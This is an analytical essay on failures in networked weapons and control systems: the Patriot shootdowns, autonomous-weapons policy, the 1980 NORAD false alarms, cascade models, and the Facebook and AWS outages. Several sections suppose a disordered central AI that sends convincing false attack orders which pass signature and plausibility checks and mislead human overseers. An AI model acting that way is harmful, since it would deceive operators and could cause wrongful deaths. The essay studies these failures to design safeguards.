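On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery was relying largely on its own picture of the sky, although it had not lost a central AI. The British Ministry of Defence's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains how this contributed to the accident.

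The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. Their screen showed a missile heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

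The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The investigators thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. They listed the battery's autonomous operation as a contributory factor, and also cited the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training and the failed identification equipment. The crew had learned to react fast and trust the system. If they had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

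In this accident, the battery had poor contact with its headquarters, and the Tornado failed to answer the identification query, most likely because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the pilots. An enemy missile would not have answered either, so the crew took the silence as a sign of an enemy. The base-rate problem from the nuclear example applies here too. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in its report on Patriot performance (2005) that friendly aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a rare identification fault could mean that most of the aircraft and missiles that failed to answer were friendly.

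The task force found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that the links between air-defence units were much worse than people had assumed. It also criticised the largely automatic operating style, which suited a heavy missile attack that never came, and called for giving operators more control.

Better communication links would have helped but are not a complete remedy. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), that unit was in contact with its headquarters, where officers saw the same false missile track and ordered the launchers made ready. The launchers were set to fire automatically, so they fired once they were made ready.

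### The case for carrying on under jamming

Military planners object to making every weapon hold fire when it loses contact, the obvious response to these accidents, because an enemy could then disable the weapons with a radio jammer. A jammer may cost far less than the weapons it stops, and an attacker would use it just before a raid. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire may not be the least harmful option, because the crew could die.

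Drone warfare has made this a practical objection. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes several weapons that can keep operating without a link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target and explodes, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the data connection, although a person normally piloted them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal.

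Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets by itself where jamming prevents radio control. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking vehicles and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts called this fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes that description.

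Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack that a person has already ordered, because otherwise the enemy could stop the attack just by jamming the link. It is a weaker reason to let the weapon choose a new target, because the weapon has also lost the information and the human oversight that might have prevented a mistake. Russia and Ukraine both keep the link to some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them. Radio jammers cannot block the cable, but it limits the drones' range and can snag.

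Even an earlier human decision becomes less useful with time. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An officer with a working link to the drones could look at the new situation and choose again, but if the link is down, the drones would have to decide which tanks the original order still covered.

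The coastal batteries could use a mixed rule. After losing contact with the centre, a battery could still shoot at missiles flying towards it and complete a shot that an officer had ordered at a ship it was still tracking. It could not fire on a ship merely because that ship was missing from the last list. Any standing authority could also expire after a set time. This rule would leave the coast open to some attacks, but it would spare a friendly ship that arrived after the list was sent. It would not remove the risk to aircraft, because a crew can mistake an aircraft for an incoming missile, as the Patriot crew did.

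The rule works only if the default is built into the weapon itself. According to Just Security, some weapons can already carry out an entire attack, and only policy or operating procedure keeps a person in charge. The Altius, a drone made by the American weapons company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. If such a drone lost its link to the operator, its behaviour would depend on whether its software treated a missing answer as a refusal.

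### What American policy requires

In 2012 the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". A drone could still complete an attack that an operator had already ordered, so the rule was not fully fail-safe. The jamming argument supports roughly this rule.

The rule does not appear in the 2023 version. The Department of Defense did keep several provisions that cover some of the same ground:

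- A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, whether or not it has a link.
- A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop, or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.
- Jamming, like degraded communications, is a listed cause of failure, and designers must minimise failures.

The second provision is slightly stricter in the 2023 text, which requires such a weapon to "obtain" further input before continuing, not just "seek" it as in the 2012 text. An unanswered request does not satisfy that requirement, so a drone that had run past its time limit with a dead link would have to stop. But a drone still inside its time and area limits gets no specific instruction about the lost link.

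The deletion probably changes less than it seems to. A drone that began choosing its own targets when it lost contact would no longer fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. It would generally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, and the 2023 text expressly covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The old rule also allowed exceptions with senior approval. Still, engineers can test a weapon against an explicit design requirement, while a definition based on what the weapon is "intended" to do leaves more room for argument.

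Supervised autonomous weapons leave a larger gap. These weapons can choose targets without waiting for a person, but an operator must be able to intervene and stop them, even when the weapon fails. The 2012 directive let them defend crewed bases and vehicles without senior review, and the 2023 version extended this exemption to networked defence by weapons located away from the base they protect. A remote operator needs a communications link to stop the weapon. Since degraded communications count as a failure, the definitions together suggest that the operator must still be able to stop the weapon when the link is poor, but the directive does not specify how.

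It also warns that the duty to minimise failure does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The Pentagon thus rejected a general rule that weapons must always hold fire when they lose contact with the centre, though it did not say what level of risk would be acceptable.

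The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) called for an update by 3 September and required a review every year. There seems to be no public report of a new version, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum contains nothing specific on lost links.

The memorandum's general requirements conflict on whether a weapon that loses contact should stop or carry on. Military AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Operators cannot do this remotely without a link, which favours stopping the weapon. The memorandum also requires robustness, meaning that a system maintains its performance even outside its intended operating conditions, which favours carrying on. An updated directive would have to specify which requirement takes priority when a weapon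 loses contact.

In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a rapid revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. Outsiders may find it hard to check the Pentagon's answer, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

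*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. If the policy did this for a network under a central AI, the same review would cover the centre, its links and the launchers. Reviewers could then ask what all twenty batteries would do if the centre went silent for all of them at once, which a review of a single battery could easily miss.

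## When peripheral systems trust a false message

A battery that receives an order seems better placed than one that hears nothing, because it has something to examine. There are four separate questions to ask about any message:

1. Did it arrive intact?
2. Did it come from the sender it names?
3. Was that sender entitled to send it?
4. Is its content true?

Computers can usually answer the first three questions, but a disordered centre can pass all three and still send an order that badly fails the fourth.

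### What a digital signature proves

Engineers use error-detecting codes to check whether a message has arrived intact. The sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Suppose the coastal centre sends the digits 4, 0 and 7 with their sum, 11. If a fault turns the 0 into a 2, the receiver calculates 13 instead of 11 and discards the message. This catches many accidental errors, but it can't detect a forgery because a forger can attach the correct sum to a false message.

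A digital signature lets receivers detect forged messages. The sender holds a private key, a long secret number, and the receivers hold a matching public key. The sender's computer calculates the signature from the private key and the whole message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even one digit of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, which answers the second question unless someone has stolen the key.

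The signature also helps with the first question, but only for damage that happens after signing. If a fault garbles the message beforehand, the computer signs the garbled version and the check succeeds. (An enemy could also record a genuine order and send it again a week later, so the signed part should include the time or a serial number.)

To answer the third question, the battery needs a list of who may order what. The harbour's fuel depot might have its own key, so its signature on a firing order would be genuine, but the battery should ignore the order.

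The fourth question is about ships at sea, so no calculation on the message can answer it. Suppose the disordered centre concludes that a ferry is a hostile warship and orders a battery to sink it. The centre's computer signs the order automatically, as it signs everything. The order arrives undamaged, it comes from the centre, and the centre is entitled to give it. A stronger signature would be better evidence of where the order came from, but not of whether the ship is a warship.

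### The American warning network in 1980

In June 1980 an American warning network twice sent false reports of a nuclear attack to Strategic Air Command (SAC). The reports came from the right sender over the right lines. The network used no AI, but as in the scenario, a centre interpreted the data and other command posts acted on the result.

The centre was NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. From inside a mountain in Colorado, it sent its analysis to SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the command centre in the Pentagon and a reserve centre in Maryland. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained that these three posts, like NORAD, also received data directly from satellites that detect the heat of missile engines and from radars that watch for missiles from submarines.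 Duty officers at the three posts therefore had two sets of figures for a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD.

NORAD sent the other posts a continuous test message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer put the main computer's results into this format. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different posts received different numbers at different times.

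NORAD's own screens received their data by a separate route and never showed the false figures. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes a first, brief episode on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody ordered an alert, but NORAD began to look for the fault.

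### The night of 3 June

The second episode lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear forces analyst, used declassified documents to reconstruct the sequence below in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The times are US Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 02:27 | SAC orders its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
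| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles launched from submarines |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
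| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false display |

A missile display conference was a routine telephone call between duty officers, who had held more than 2,000 of them in the first half of that year. A threat assessment conference was rarer. It brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and triggered measures to protect the forces, including the take-off in the Pacific. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but according to Hart and Goldwater, nobody had ever called one.

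About 100 B-52 crews started their engines in response to the alert, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the aircraft meant to serve as the national command post in a nuclear war taxied into position for take-off. It stopped there after the submarine missiles vanished from the Pentagon's displays, according to a fact sheet that the president's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), sent to the Defense Department. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours.

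Hoping to reproduce the fault, NORAD then ran its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June, and on 6 June the false data returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and Maryland's showed 2,020. A software trap that NORAD had installed to catch the error did not stop it. SAC's crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The conference call ended after four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going until 17 minutes after the first display.

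### Where the accounts conflict

Hart and Goldwater wrote that SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display on 3 June and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Podvig points out that no other account mentions the call. If it happened, SAC probably knew that NORAD saw no launch before it ordered the engines started. The memorandum to Carter doesn't mention that SAC's display cleared or that the engines were ordered shut down, so it makes the alarm seem continuous.

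Borning says the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, which cannot be reconciled with the other records. The figure of 33 minutes has much better support, because it comes from a memorandum written that week and fits NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*. The records also conflict over 6 June. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts the response below that level.

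Historians also disagree about the date of a telephone call that woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive dated it to an earlier false alarm in November 1979, when simulated attack data got into the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places it on 3 June 1980.

The cause is not completely certain. Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get it to fail again in tests. Podvig notes that random 2s also do not explain the display of 9,000 missiles in May or of 6 missiles on 6 June. The chip is still the most likely source, since all the episodes involved the same device.

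### Why the crews ran to their aircraft

The displays on 3 June were wrong on the fourth question, because no missiles were coming. They were also wrong on the first, because the multiplexer had damaged the message, but the error checks did not reveal the damage. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that the computers removed a message's error check as it passed through the system and later attached a new one. In the earlier example, a computer would remove the sum of 11, the chip would turn the 0 into a 2, and a computer would then attach a new sum of 13, so the receiver would find nothing wrong.

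A digital signature would have had the same weakness if the multiplexer had added it. If the main computer had signed the message instead, SAC would have detected the damage as soon as it checked the signature.

The more puzzling part is SAC's reaction, because its officers could see the direct sensor data. Those data showed no attack. Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was wrong, and gave three reasons:

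- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different posts were receiving different numbers.

The officers did not have to believe the display to act on it, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. A number on the screen was enough, whatever the sensors showed. In the scenario's terms, he had standing authority, and the trigger was a single line of data. A computer with the same rule would also have started the engines, even if it was receiving the sensor data through another cable. Adding a sensor doesn't help until someone changes the rule to take account of it.

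SAC's rule was so sensitive because by 1980 its armed bombers waited on the ground. They had once stayed in the air around the clock, as Brown (1980) reminded Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. On the ground, crews had to get ready on any warning, however doubtful, to escape in time, and they could shut the engines down again. Sending the bombers to attack required many more decisions by senior military and civilian leaders. The response never reached that stage, and no one launched a missile.

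Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO witnesses told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the better case for June 1980 itself, since the president was never asked for a decision and no sensor detected an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, objects that officers might have taken the same numbers far more seriously if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or the two countries had been in a serious crisis.

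### Making a false message easier to catch

NORAD changed the test message so that it reported only the state of the communications link and had no space for the number of missiles. If the system sent a message that contained missile numbers, an alarm went off in NORAD's own command post.

The old format allowed one wrong digit to turn a test into an attack. If every attack message had to begin with a particular 32-bit pattern, a randomly scrambled test message would have about one chance in four billion of starting with it. For the same reason, the coastal centre's regular signal should have no field in which a target could appear. These changes protect well against a faulty chip but hardly at all against a disordered AI, which would write a false attack message in the correct format.

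The alarm at NORAD dealt with a second problem. Until June, the crew there could not see what the system was sending to the other posts, so the people best able to recognise the error never saw it. Brown's August memorandum listed this as one of three causes, along with the failed circuit and the weak error checks. He wrote that fixing any one of them beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alerts. The Pentagon also planned a stronger error check, a cyclic redundancy code, which treats the whole message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. With a 16-digit binary remainder, such a code misses only about one badly garbled message in 65,000.

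SAC also changed its rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors. The NORAD chronology describes a stricter version, in which SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it. The full procedures may have gone further. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report released in January 2025, describes a conference call to explain the procedures to every command, but censors removed the instructions.

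The senators' figures give a rough idea of how much it helps to compare a display with the sensors. In the first half of 1980, officers held 69 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or one about every 63 hours. A conference would start during a 33-minute false display about once in 115 times. NORAD spokesmen said that its equipment sent false data two or three times a year. If there were three false displays a year, all as long as the one on 3 June, SAC would have alerted its crews three times a year under the old rule, but only about once in 38 years if it also needed a simultaneous detection. Most false displays were much shorter, which would make these alerts rarer still, but the calculation assumes that the two kinds of event are independent. The drawback of needing both is that the bombers would stay on the ground in any real attack that the direct sensors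 missed.

A second source helps only if it provides evidence about the fact in dispute. A coastal battery's radar can confirm that a ship is eight kilometres away but not that it is hostile. To check that part of the centre's message, the battery would need another source, such as a camera, a patrol boat or a radio call to the ship.

Plausibility limits are another simple check. On 3 June, less than 20 minutes after the first intercontinental missile appeared on any screen, a display showed 220 of them as already landed. The flight takes about half an hour. A computer could have rejected that display by arithmetic alone, just as a battery could reject a report of a freighter travelling at 200 knots.

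The limits must come from physics where possible, because limits based on an enemy's expected behaviour are riskier. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false partly because an attack with only five seemed unlikely. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had mistaken sunlight for missiles. Petrov was right, but if designers had made his reasoning a fixed rule to ignore small attacks, an enemy who learned of it could have exploited it.

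A disordered AI would make plausibility checks less useful. Two of the officers' three reasons for disbelief were that the numbers followed no pattern and that they differed from post to post, both because the digits were random. An AI centre could send every post the same detailed account of an attack, with realistic flight times. The officers' only remaining reason for doubt would be that the sensors had detected nothing, and they would lose that too if the AI processed the sensor data before anyone saw it.

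### How much proof each act needs

SAC's old rule was too sensitive, but it made sense to require less proof for starting an engine than for launching a missile. A short calculation shows how much less. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is really under way. Let *C* be the harm done by acting when there is no attack, and *L* the additional harm suffered by failing to act when there is one. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C* and holding back costs *p* × *L*. Acting is better when

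*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

The numbers below are invented.

| Act | *C* | *L* | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the bombers' engines in calm times | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Start them in a crisis, in view of a nervous enemy | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Launch nuclear missiles | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

The first row supports SAC's practice of preparing the bombers on weak evidence. The last row sets a much higher standard. In the earlier example of the isolated battery, silence plus two independent alarms meant a real attack 95 per cent of the time, and even that would not justify a launch here.

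The middle row shows that an act one country can reverse can still do harm abroad. Soviet observers might have noticed some of the preparations on 3 June, and Borning worried that an alert on one side could lead to an alert on the other. Pentagon officials said they saw no rise in Soviet readiness. When reporters asked whether another false alarm could start such a chain reaction, officials would not rule it out.

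The rule for the coastal batteries could require more evidence at each step towards firing. A message from the centre alone would be enough for a crew to go to its stations and warm up the radar. Loading a missile would require a second source, and firing at a ship would require a valid order and direct evidence about that ship. The rule should be part of the battery's own software, because a disordered centre could otherwise order the battery to skip a step.

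### When a battery refuses a valid order

Commanders can object that a battery which tests its orders will sometimes refuse a valid one. Suppose it fires only if two outside sources confirm the target, and each source is available 95 per cent of the time. Even if neither source ever makes a mistake, the battery will refuse almost one valid order in ten. An enemy who jams one of the sources can make the battery refuse nearly all valid orders.

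The senators raised a version of this objection. They wrote that the command posts had handled the false data well, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of nonsense. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

The objection is strongest when there is no time to wait. A battery with a missile coming straight at it cannot wait for a patrol boat, so it should be free to defend itself relying on its own sensors, as it would after losing contact. The objection is much weaker for an attack on a distant port, which can be delayed by an hour.

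It also helps to let the battery question an order only by checking a short list of facts that its commanders agreed on in peacetime, such as whether the ship is inside the permitted area and whether a second source has identified it. The battery does not need to judge whether the order is wise. If a check fails, it can report which one and ask for confirmation from a person who does not depend on the centre's data. Commanders would know in advance when the battery will refuse, which they cannot know with a frightened crew.

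Brown's worry is actually a reason in favour of the checks. A crew that gets one false alarm in several decades is more likely to take an alarm seriously than a crew that gets several a year and so has good reason to doubt the next one.

### Podvig's doubts about the human in the loop

Brown assured Carter that ambiguous computer information could not lead to irretrievable action, because people would catch every false alert. Hart and Goldwater also credited people with correctly judging what the machines got wrong. But Podvig concludes from the same events that having a human in the loop guarantees very little.

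Podvig's evidence is how long the officers took to stop. They had sensor data showing no attack, and NORAD repeatedly said there was none, yet 24 minutes into the incident the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, a step that launches an aircraft. The senators explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, and it is hard to see why ending a false alarm should require that step.

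SAC's behaviour on 6 June supports him more strongly. Everyone involved knew by then the system was producing false warnings, and the command posts had kept a telephone line open since the first incident so that people could override the displays. The crews started their engines anyway, and SAC kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

Podvig thinks the officers were following checklists based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. He suspects the same assumption shaped their judgement when they departed from the checklists. If so, a person who follows a bad rule adds little more protection than a computer with the same rule.

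People still made a difference in 1980. They took only steps that they could undo, and even Borning, a critic of the system, thought that human judgement had been essential. But it was an easy test, because there was no acute military crisis that night, the sensors had detected no missiles, and the numbers were absurd.

An AI could make the test harder. Podvig asks his readers to imagine that the officers had seen an assessment written by a sophisticated AI instead of a row of random digits. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, shares this concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expected AI to spread through neighbouring intelligence and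 conventional systems, where it could give leaders false confidence in what they were seeing. People also tend to trust machines too much, and he thinks the stress and haste of a crisis make this worse.

The officers in 1980 had independent evidence and enough time to use it. According to Podvig, their checklist had no item that let them declare the display untrustworthy and stop responding to it.

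## How one fault spreads through connected systems

A false message that makes one battery fire may sink one ship. The result is a catastrophe if many batteries fire, which a single fault can cause through a cascade or a common trigger. In a cascade, each failure helps cause the next, so one battery's shot sets off another's. With a common trigger, units that follow identical rules react to the same event without affecting one another.

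### What barriers between batteries can stop

Suppose one coastal battery fires at a ferry by mistake. A neighbouring battery's radar detects the missile, its software classes the missile as an enemy attack, and the battery fires at the launch site. A third battery detects the second missile and does the same. In this kind of failure, called a cascade, each launch triggers the next. If the centre instead sends all twenty batteries an empty list of friendly ships, each battery fires at the ships in its own range regardless of what the others do.

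Both events could end with twenty launches in a few minutes, and an investigator might find them hard to tell apart. The difference is that a crew could have ended the cascade by stopping the first launch, but after the empty list the other nineteen batteries would have fired anyway.

Barriers between the batteries have the same limitation. The navy could program each battery to ignore missiles that come from its own coast, or place the batteries outside one another's radar range. Either measure would stop the cascade but wouldn't protect against the empty list, which goes directly from the centre to each battery. To deal with the list, the navy would have to make the batteries check it, give them different rules, or limit how many of them can fire.

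### The branching model

A simple calculation shows how large a cascade is likely to get. Let *R* be the average number of further wrongful actions that each wrongful action directly causes. The first action causes *R* others on average, those cause *R*² between them, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

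| *R* | Expected total from one wrongful action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Between the second row and the third, *R* rises by less than a fifth, but the total quadruples. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it continues until the weapons run out or something changes.

Barriers are therefore very effective when *R* is close to 1. If a barrier blocks half of the ways one shot can set off another, *R* falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and the expected total falls from 20 to about 1.9. The barrier does not change the damage from an empty list.

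Cascades also vary widely around this average. If the number of shots that each shot causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random events, more than half of all cascades at *R* = 0.95 end after one or two shots. The average is 20 because a few run into the hundreds. A navy that had seen several small incidents stop by themselves could easily conclude that it had nothing to worry about. Measuring *R* directly would also be hard, because the navy would have to observe roughly 150 wrongful actions to tell an *R* of 0.8 from an *R* of 0.95 with reasonable confidence.

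The model makes some strong assumptions:

- *R* stays the same throughout. In practice, crews might hold their fire after the first mistake, which would lower it, or become more nervous, which would raise it.
- The supply of units never runs out. In a network of only twenty batteries, the average at *R* = 0.95 would be well below 20, because later shots would find fewer batteries left to set off.
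- Every later action has a single earlier action as its cause. A battery that ignores one nearby explosion but reacts to three does not fit.

The model is better for comparing designs than for predicting the number of launches. It can also account for a common trigger. If an empty list made five batteries in a very large network fire, and each shot then started a cascade with an *R* of 0.8, the expected total would be 25 launches.

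### Facebook's servers withdraw together

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable for about six hours. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) explains that some of the company's smaller facilities run DNS servers, which translate website names into the numerical addresses of machines. These servers also advertise their own location so that other networks can find them. Facebook had programmed each server to withdraw this advertisement if it could not reach the company's data centres, because that probably meant the server had a bad connection.

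The rule works well when a single server loses its connection, because requests go to another server and users notice nothing. On that day, however, engineers doing routine maintenance accidentally disconnected the whole backbone, the network that joins the data centres. Every DNS server lost contact, so they all followed the rule and withdrew. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* reports that, from outside, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables out of Facebook's data centres all at once.

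A common trigger made all the servers withdraw. No server caused another to do so, so barriers between them would not have helped. The rule assumed that when a server lost contact, the trouble was near that server, and this became false for all of them at once. The withdrawals did not cause the whole outage, because the data centres were cut off anyway, but they made the repair harder because many of the tools Facebook's engineers would have used relied on the same address book.

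A coastal battery that locks its launchers when it loses contact with the centre follows much the same rule. If one battery locks, its neighbours may be able to cover the gap, but if twenty lock at once, the coast is undefended. If the batteries were set to fire instead, the same broken link would cause twenty launches. To test for this, the navy would need to disarm all twenty and disconnect them from the centre at the same time.

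### Amazon's health checks remove healthy machines

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began with a common trigger and continued as a cascade. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence, which lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

An outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region began when the address-book entry for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use, became empty. Three copies of a program kept the entry up to date, and one had fallen far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan for the entry was newer than the one in force, but this was no longer true when it applied the plan, so it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the database in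 that region. Services that needed a new connection to the database all failed as a result.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the failures kept spreading:

1. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had been unable to complete its regular checks on them, because the checks used the database. It now had so many servers to re-register that its attempts expired before it could finish, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines until the system recovered at 5:28 a.m.
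2. The system that gives new virtual machines their network settings then had a backlog of its own, so machines started up without working connections.
3. Amazon's load balancers, which share out traffic, test their machines regularly and stop using any that fail. These health checks began to fail on sound machines because the network settings had not arrived. A machine would fail a check, leave service, pass the next check and return.
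4. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks fell behind, which set off an automatic failover that took still more working capacity out of service.

At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover. The healthy machines came back into service, and the connection errors stopped. The addresses had been missing for about two and a half hours, but the effects continued for almost twelve hours after the addresses were restored. A cascade started by a disordered centre might likewise continue after the centre is corrected.

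AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data service if that service failed to respond. During the outage, the service responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and the site locked out legitimate users.

It makes sense to take a machine out of service when it fails a test, just as it made sense for a single Facebook server to withdraw. The harm came when many machines went out of service at once. AWS therefore plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. A limit on the total has an advantage over a barrier between units because it works regardless of what makes the units act together.

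The coastal navy could use the same idea by allowing no more than two batteries to fire at ships in any ten minutes unless an officer outside the network agreed. The count would have to be kept independently of the centre, or the centre's disorder could corrupt it. A serious drawback is that a limit of two would weaken the defence against a real fleet, so the navy might set a higher limit in wartime and exempt fire at incoming missiles.

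### Machines that react to one another's weapons

Weapons can set one another off without any data link. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship USS Missouri was off the coast of Kuwait when Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile at it. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. According to the US Department of Defense's later account, the gun was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, killing nobody. (Some people have doubted this account, because a Phalanx would not normally treat chaff as a threat, and suspect that an operator fired by accident. No evidence for that has come out.)

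If the official account is right, the Jarrett's gun fired automatically at chaff that the Missouri had launched to defend itself. No computer on the Missouri had sent a message to the Jarrett, so no barrier in a data network could have prevented the shots. The exchange went no further because nothing on the Missouri fired back automatically. The two ships were also on the same side, and their crews could talk to each other.

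In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it with the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators have since improved the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no similar authority can halt the automated forces of two warring countries. Each side also keeps its software secret, so neither can test in advance how the two systems will interact.

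A harmless case from 2011 shows how two sensible rules can produce a runaway result. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because the second seller did not own a copy and would have to buy one. Each round of changes multiplied the prices by about 1.268, so they rose nearly elevenfold in ten rounds. The price passed 23 million dollars before somebody stepped in.

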